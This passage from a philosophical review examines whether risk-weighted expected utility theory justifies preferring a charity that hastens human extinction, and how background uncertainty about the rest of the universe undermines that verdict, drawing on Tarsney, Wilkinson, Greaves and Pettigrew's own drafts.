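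Past human lives cannot make up the difference. About 10^11 people have ever lived, so at fifty years each their lives could hold at most about 5 × 10^12 utiles. Uncertainty about the past welfare of other animals could be large enough, since Tarsney cites estimates that imply more than 10^21 vertebrates have lived on Earth. If a donor's 25th and 75th percentiles for the average vertebrate life were equivalent to half a day of extraordinary human suffering and half a day of equally intense pleasure, her interquartile range for their total welfare would be about 3 × 10^18 utiles, roughly what the Laplace case requires. Many people who count animals could hardly claim to know more than that. Someone who gives fish and small mammals almost no weight would have to rely on uncertainty about the rest of the universe, which could be far larger but is supported by less evidence.

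Under Tarsney's definition, this uncertainty counts as background uncertainty only if it is independent of how humanity's future turns out.

### Wilkinson on fanaticism

Hayden Wilkinson used the same mathematics for a different purpose. He uses "fanaticism" for the view that, for any modest certain good and any tiny probability, some payoff is large enough that a gamble with that probability of winning it is better than the certain good. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) argues that rejecting this view has worse implications than accepting it.

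Suppose someone refuses such a gamble no matter how large the payoff is. Wilkinson adds a Cauchy-shaped uncertainty about the value of life in ancient Egypt, which neither option affects. If this uncertainty is wide enough, the gamble dominates the safe option, and she has to take it. Her choice now depends on her uncertainty about ancient Egypt, which Wilkinson finds absurd. Then he replaces Egypt with the ancient Indus Valley, where archaeologists have much more left to discover. She could spend years finding out exactly how good life was there. If adding a known amount to every outcome never changes her rankings, she can predict that, whatever she learns, she will prefer not to gamble, yet she has to gamble until she does the research.

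Wilkinson's argument targets people who reject fanaticism, but Pettigrew's donor already accepts it in his sense. With R(p) = p^k, every positive probability keeps some weight, so she will accept a gamble at any positive probability if the payoff is large enough. Her choices still have the instability he describes. At k = 2, she would choose HFF if she were unsure enough about the background value, but learning that value would make her switch to QEF, whatever it turned out to be.

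That is a reason to doubt REU as a rule for valuing whole worlds. It is much weaker as a defence of QEF, because the donor has no such historian and must choose without knowing the background value.

Tarsney finds the dependence on remote facts less strange than Wilkinson does. He imagines Methuselah, the only sentient being who will ever exist, choosing between 100 happy years for certain and a 10 per cent chance of 1,500. Tarsney thinks either choice is reasonable. Then he adds a box that will give Methuselah a random number of further years, happy or unhappy, drawn from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 10,000 years. Without the box, Methuselah could justify the safe option on the grounds that it guaranteed him at least 100 happy years. With the box, it no longer does, and the gamble gives him a better chance of reaching any given total, including 100 happy years.

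The example explains why uncertainty about the background can remove a reason for caution. Wilkinson's second case is still odd, though, because the donor knows that any answer would bring that reason back.

### Arguments from the long run

In a separate group of arguments, the uncertainty comes from a person's other choices. Thoma (2019) argued in *Risk aversion and the long run* that REU and expected utility theory lead to approximately the same choices when people evaluate whole courses of action instead of single decisions. Zhao made a similar argument about moral decisions in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*. In one of his examples, an official can save 400 of 1,000 infected people for certain or take an even chance of saving everyone or no one. Across 100 independent outbreaks, the risky policy has less than a 3 per cent chance of saving fewer people than the safe one. Zhao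 concludes that all but extraordinarily risk-averse people would prefer the risky policy and should follow it each time.

Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, defends risk aversion against these arguments, though he accepts much of their mathematics. He proves that REU gives the same verdict as expected value in a single decision if enough independent gambles follow it, and he presents this as an instance of Tarsney's more general point about backgrounds. But he denies that the two theories agree in every case that matters. However many gambles follow, some decision has stakes high enough for the theories to disagree, and he thinks a moral theory most needs to be right about decisions like that.

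The long run can also be much longer than Wilkinson suggests, which strengthens his conclusion. He compares one certain cure for blindness with a 1 per cent chance of 101 cures, and says that at k = 2 eleven repetitions are enough to make the gamble better. But eleven gambles have about a 90 per cent chance of curing nobody, and by his own formula their REU is about 1.1 cures, against 11 for the safe option. The gamble becomes better only after about 320,000 repetitions, because its expected value is just 1 per cent higher.

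The long-run arguments fit extinction especially poorly because they need independent gambles, and repeated gifts to HFF all bear on the same future. Zhao illustrates this with a hundred bets that each win $200 or lose $100. If a single coin toss settles them all, they amount to one bet that wins $20,000 or loses $10,000, so repetition removes none of the risk. He also excludes any decision whose stakes far outweigh those of all the others.

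A donor's unrelated choices wouldn't supply enough uncertainty either. A million independent gambles, each with a standard deviation of a billion utiles, have a combined standard deviation of only 10^12. HFF overtakes SQ at k = 2 only if the standard deviation exceeds 10^17, and only the wider world could provide that much uncertainty.

In *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, Wilkinson (2022) gives a different argument for risk neutrality. Evidential decision theory evaluates an option by what choosing it would indicate about the world. Wilkinson argues that, on plausible empirical assumptions, this theory implies risk neutrality in moral decisions. Pettigrew's donor could avoid that argument by rejecting evidential decision theory.

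### Whose objection is it?

*Exceeding Expectations* appeared two years before Pettigrew's preprint, and neither it nor Wilkinson's papers on fanaticism and the long run discuss Pettigrew's charities. Pettigrew thanks Tarsney and Wilkinson for comments on an earlier draft but does not say what they objected to. The objection to his argument therefore combines other people's results. Quiggin, and Thoma and Weisberg, had shown that background risk weakens the risk aversion of rules like REU, and Tarsney supplied the stronger dominance result and the case for a wide background.

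## Ways to keep the risk-averse verdict, and what Pettigrew has replied

A donor who wants to keep Pettigrew's ranking can reject one of the assumptions behind the results on background uncertainty. She can deny that the background is independent of humanity's future, or that she should be cautious about the total value of the world. She can also leave most of the universe out of the total, or argue that an infinite universe has no total.

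### If the background is not independent

The same facts may determine how well life goes here and elsewhere. If intelligent species usually end up enslaving most of their members, distant civilizations are mostly miserable and ours is more likely to become so. The long miserable future would then tend to occur alongside a bad background. Risk-weighted expected utility (REU) gives the most weight to the worst worlds, so that future would count for more than it does when the background is independent.

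The following new calculations use Pettigrew's inputs to examine how strong this correlation would have to be. Suppose the background is so wide that even 10^19 utiles hardly changes a world's rank. A change to a world then counts in proportion to the slope of the risk function R at that rank. Suppose also that the long miserable future occurs only in the worse half of backgrounds and the long happy future only in the better half, each spread evenly across its half. Their average weights are then 2(1 − 2^−k) and 2 × 2^−k respectively, so harms outweigh equal gains by a factor of 2^k − 1.

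At k = 2 that factor is only three, but the long happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one. To outweigh that, k must exceed about 6.7. Someone that cautious would choose one happy life for certain over a 50% chance of a hundred happy lives.

A stronger correlation needs less caution. The table gives the lead of the Happy Future Fund (HFF) over the status quo (SQ), in utiles.

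| Backgrounds in which the miserable and happy futures occur | HFF's lead at k = 1.5 | HFF's lead at k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 1,001 million | 1,001 million |
| Worse half, better half | 702 million | 491 million |
| Worst 10%, best 10% | 306 million | 83 million |
| Worst 1%, best 1% | 87 million | −9 million |

At k = 2, the lead disappears when the two futures occur only in about the worst and best 2 per cent of backgrounds. At k = 1.5, the figure is about 0.02 per cent.

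Sharp cut-offs like these are artificial. Suppose instead that the background value is normally distributed, and that learning that the long future would be happy would raise the donor's estimate of it, while learning that it would be miserable would lower her estimate by the same amount. At k = 2, HFF falls behind only if each shift is at least 3.3 standard deviations. Learning that humanity would flourish would then have to raise her estimate of the value of the rest of the universe so far that she had previously seen only about a one in two thousand chance of its being at least that high.

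Nearly all of this effect comes from the happy future. The slope of p^k is never more than k, so even if misery occurs only in the very worst worlds, its weight is at most k. If the happy future is equally likely whatever the background, HFF remains the better choice until k reaches about 100. To keep the risk-averse verdict, the donor must therefore think both that a miserable universe makes misery here more likely and that humanity has almost no chance of a long happy future unless things are going superbly everywhere else. In the last row of the table, at k = 2, HFF becomes the better choice again if 1 per cent of the happy future's probability is spread evenly over all backgrounds.

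The correlation also depends on where the uncertainty comes from. How good life was for Cretaceous fish is weak evidence about whether an oligarchy will enslave humanity, while the fate of other civilizations might be much stronger evidence. But if the uncertainty about past animals is larger than the uncertainty about other civilizations, a universe full of miserable civilizations need not rank near the bottom overall.

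Correlation weakens the objection in one respect. When the background was independent, wide enough and had suitable tails, HFF was better for every risk function. But if misery occurs only in the worse half of worlds, HFF lowers the chance of reaching any level of value in that half, so a sufficiently cautious donor can refuse it. She has to be far more cautious than Pettigrew's argument originally required.

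### Caution about one's own difference

A donor could say that she is cautious about the difference she makes, whatever the rest of the world is like. The background then doesn't affect her choice, because it is the same whether or not she gives. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) call this difference-making risk aversion, and measure a person's difference by how much better the outcome is than if she had done nothing. In one of their examples, Evie believes that preventing extinction does the most good in expectation, but she gives her $1,000 to global health because the money would almost certainly achieve next to nothing against extinction.

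This attitude might justify refusing HFF, but it cannot justify giving to the Quiet End Foundation (QEF). If a gift to QEF makes a difference, it is a hundred times more likely to prevent the long happy future than the long miserable one. Its expected difference is about −1,001 million utiles, and under a risk-averse rule a gamble's value is never higher than its expected value. Doing nothing is therefore better than giving to QEF for every donor who is risk-averse in this way. At k = 1.5, assuming that a gift matters only when it causes or prevents extinction, HFF scores about −15 million and QEF about −1,517 million.

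Pettigrew's ranking differs because it applies REU to outcomes for the whole world, where a gift to QEF serves as insurance against the worst outcome. Someone who considers only the difference she makes sees a gift that will probably do nothing and might destroy a billion good years. In a note, Greaves and colleagues class Pettigrew's argument with those that do not concern difference-making.

Even as a reason only to refuse HFF, difference-making risk aversion has a problem, because it can favour stochastically dominated options. In their example, the world's value if the donor does nothing depends on a fair coin, and is 10 on heads and 0 on tails. Option A raises these values to 20 and 10. Option B leaves the value at 10 on heads and raises it to 20 + x on tails. For any positive x, B stochastically dominates A, since both give an even chance of 10 and B's other outcome is better. But A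 is certain to add 10, while B adds either nothing or 20 + x. At k = 2, a difference-making donor chooses A whenever x is below 20. If x is 19, for example, she prefers an even chance of 10 or 20 to an even chance of 10 or 39.

Groups of such people can also do worse than they need to. Greaves and colleagues imagine two donors, Rio and Renzo, who can each either save two lives for certain, causing a small harm as a side effect, or take a gamble that saves four or none. The gambles are linked so that exactly one will succeed. If both donors gamble, they save four lives and do no harm. If each is cautious about his own contribution, both take the safe option, and together they save four lives but cause two harms.

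Greaves and colleagues conclude that these preferences cannot be purely benevolent, but they don't say it is wrong to have them. They suggest that people may really want their own lives to mean something. That motive might excuse Evie, but it is a poor basis for an argument about what total utilitarianism implies. The blog post *Better difference-making views* proposes several repairs, such as no longer treating inaction as the default. It concedes that most of them let the ranking of two options depend on whether a third is available, and that they could favour risky bets even more than risk neutrality does, which is the opposite of what Pettigrew's donor wants.

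### Counting only human beings

Pettigrew's model measures value only by human pleasure and pain, so animals and aliens contribute nothing and the background consists mainly of past human lives. Those lives contain at most about 5 × 10^12 utiles. At k = 2, HFF overtakes SQ only when the standard deviation of the background exceeds 1.7 × 10^17 utiles, more than 30,000 times that total. Uncertainty about human history would reduce HFF's deficit of about 18 million utiles by less than 600.

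So a donor who thinks that only humans matter can keep Pettigrew's ranking, at least if there are no humans elsewhere in the universe. But Pettigrew aims his argument at longtermists, and few of them hold that view. Their largest estimates of the future's value include digital minds. A longtermist who counts a simulated mind because it can suffer has no obvious reason to ignore a fish or an alien that can also suffer.

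Pettigrew does not defend the restriction either. In the January draft of his paper, *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (2022), he says that he adopts a simple measure of value for concreteness, not because he thinks it correct. He argues that including animals and artificial minds would change little, but his argument does not allow for an uncertain background.

Cosmology makes the restriction harder to apply. In his paper on evidential decision theory, Wilkinson points out that several leading theories predict an infinite universe with infinitely many identical instances of every local physical phenomenon, including beings physically identical to us, with histories like ours. To exclude them, a donor would have to appeal to where they live or whom they descend from. But longtermists usually accept that a life's value does not depend on when or where it occurs, a claim Wilkinson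 calls Impartiality in *The unexpected value of the future*.

### Undefined and infinite totals

Expected values can be undefined even if every possible world has a finite total value. Wilkinson illustrates this with the Pasadena game, in which someone tosses a coin until it first lands heads. If that takes n tosses, the size of the payoff is 2^n/n, and it is a gain when n is odd and a loss when n is even. The probability of n tosses is 1/2^n, so the expected value is 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on. Adding these terms in a different order can give any total, and nothing about the game makes one order correct. A gamble with any chance of leading to the Pasadena game has the same problem. Wilkinson argues that our evidence about the long-run future supports a distribution with a similar problem, so expected value theory alone cannot rank any of our options.

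He mentions risk-sensitive theories, including some versions of REU, as a possible way out, but doesn't endorse them. Pettigrew's risk functions would not provide it. If the background has a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are very thick, any k above 1 makes the upper tail's contribution finite but leaves the lower tail's infinite, so every option has an REU of minus infinity.

The objection to Pettigrew still holds despite this problem, because Tarsney's dominance results do not depend on averages. With a Cauchy background, the difference in REU between HFF and SQ is also finite when added up level by level, even though neither REU is finite.

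An infinite universe is a harder case. If it contains infinitely many good lives and infinitely many bad ones, there is no total for HFF to raise, so the chances cannot be compared. REU for the whole world fails for the same reason. One repair is to compare two worlds place by place and add up the differences. This works if the worlds differ only in humanity's future. But the objection also requires comparing a good future for humanity in one kind of universe with a bad future in another. Those worlds may differ in infinitely many places, and the sum of the differences may not converge.

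Pettigrew's ranking could still be defended here if worlds with different backgrounds cannot be compared. A donor might then apply REU to each possible background separately. A known background makes no difference to REU, so at k = 2 she would prefer QEF in every case. She could then argue that an option that is better whatever the background must be better overall. This principle conflicts with stochastic dominance in a finite universe, but the conflict cannot arise if no ranking across backgrounds exists. This is probably the best way to defend Pettigrew's ranking without giving up longtermist assumptions about who counts, but it depends on there being no acceptable way to compare infinite worlds in general.

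Evidential decision theory gives a reason to reject the risk-averse verdict. Wilkinson argues that, if infinitely many people face the same decision, a donor's choice is evidence about what infinitely many of them will do. The donor is then effectively choosing between endless repetitions of HFF and endless repetitions of QEF. If the outcomes are independent, the average result of each is almost certain to equal its expected value, so even a very cautious donor should choose HFF.

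This avoids the problem with the usual long-run arguments, because each gift affects a different humanity. But the argument still works only if the donor accepts evidential decision theory, and it is weaker if the fates of different civilizations are correlated. Wilkinson lists this correlation among the complications he has to address.

### Pettigrew's drafts and replies

Pettigrew does not appear to have published a reply to the background objection. Neither the August 2022 draft nor the 2024 article discusses background uncertainty.

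In the most relevant passage, from the January 2022 draft, Pettigrew considers a problem for Sheila, who in that version is a birdwatcher planning two trips. On the first she can see 49 new species for certain, or 100 if the migration has not started and none if it has. On the second she can see 49 other new species for certain, or 100 if the migration has started and none if it has not. She thinks the migration is as likely to have started as not. If she is risk-averse, she takes the safe option both times and sees 98 species, although taking both gambles would have guaranteed her 100.

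Pettigrew answers that it depends on what she knows. If she doesn't know about the second choice when she makes the first, her mistake is no worse than one that expected utility theory also permits, where someone who gains evidence between two bets can end up with a pair that is certain to lose money. If she does know, she can foresee that after choosing the first gamble she would also choose the second, because it would bring her total to exactly 100, whereas the safe option would leave it at 49 or 149. She therefore takes both gambles.

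On this reply, the unknown result of one trip can affect how Sheila should choose the next. The background objection applies the same reasoning to everything else she is unsure about. Pettigrew gives no reason to count the birds she might see on Wednesday in Tuesday's decision but leave out the rest of the universe.

He dropped this passage from the August draft and added one about unanimous preferences. Ann is risk-neutral and Bob is slightly risk-averse. One of them must face a coin toss that gives 12 utiles or takes away 8. If Ann faces it, Bob gets nothing, and if Bob faces it, Ann gets one utile for certain. Both prefer that Ann face it, but the total is one utile higher if Bob does, however the coin lands. Pettigrew accepts that his theory overrides their shared preference, because any plausible theory concerned with total utility would do the same. A donor who agrees with him can hardly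 switch to difference-making risk aversion, which sometimes favors the option with the worse prospects for total utility.

The 2024 article leaves out Ann and Bob. In a note on its version of Sheila's choice, Pettigrew explains that he sets the extra lives after Sheila's death so that she cannot be choosing the safe option to spare herself regret or disappointment.

He also added a paragraph on people whose uncertainty is too vague for a single set of probabilities. He argues that they should rank QEF above HFF if every probability function they consider reasonable does. However, the functions he tested differ only in the chances they assign to the four futures. A donor who is unsure how wide the background uncertainty is will have some functions that favour QEF and others that favour HFF, so Pettigrew's principle does not determine which she should prefer.

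In online discussion of the paper, Pettigrew replied to several other objections. He agreed that a theory based on regret might explain the same cautious choices, and said one would have to look at cases where it and Buchak's theory disagree. When a reader said that most people would find his conclusion insane, he answered that expected utility theory also gives unintuitive results for the far future. Another reader doubted that a billion years of misery was possible, since people could end their lives. Pettigrew replied that hope, attachment to others and the instinct to survive often keep people alive when their lives are no longer worth living.

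The probability of misery could give Pettigrew a stronger reply to the background objection than any he has made. In the January draft, HFF raises the probability of the long happy future only three times as much as that of the long miserable one, rather than a hundred times as much. He defended this by arguing that safety work can itself create dangers. For example, researchers who engineer more dangerous viruses to study them might lose control of one, and someone could then use it to hold whole societies to ransom.

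With the January figures, k = 2 and a normal background, HFF overtakes SQ only when the background's standard deviation reaches about 4.8 × 10^18 utiles, and it overtakes QEF only at about 1.1 × 10^19. The second threshold is more than sixty times the one in the published version and about five times the uncertainty from past vertebrates in the earlier rough estimate. A donor who accepted the January figures would therefore need much more uncertainty about the rest of the universe to prefer HFF.
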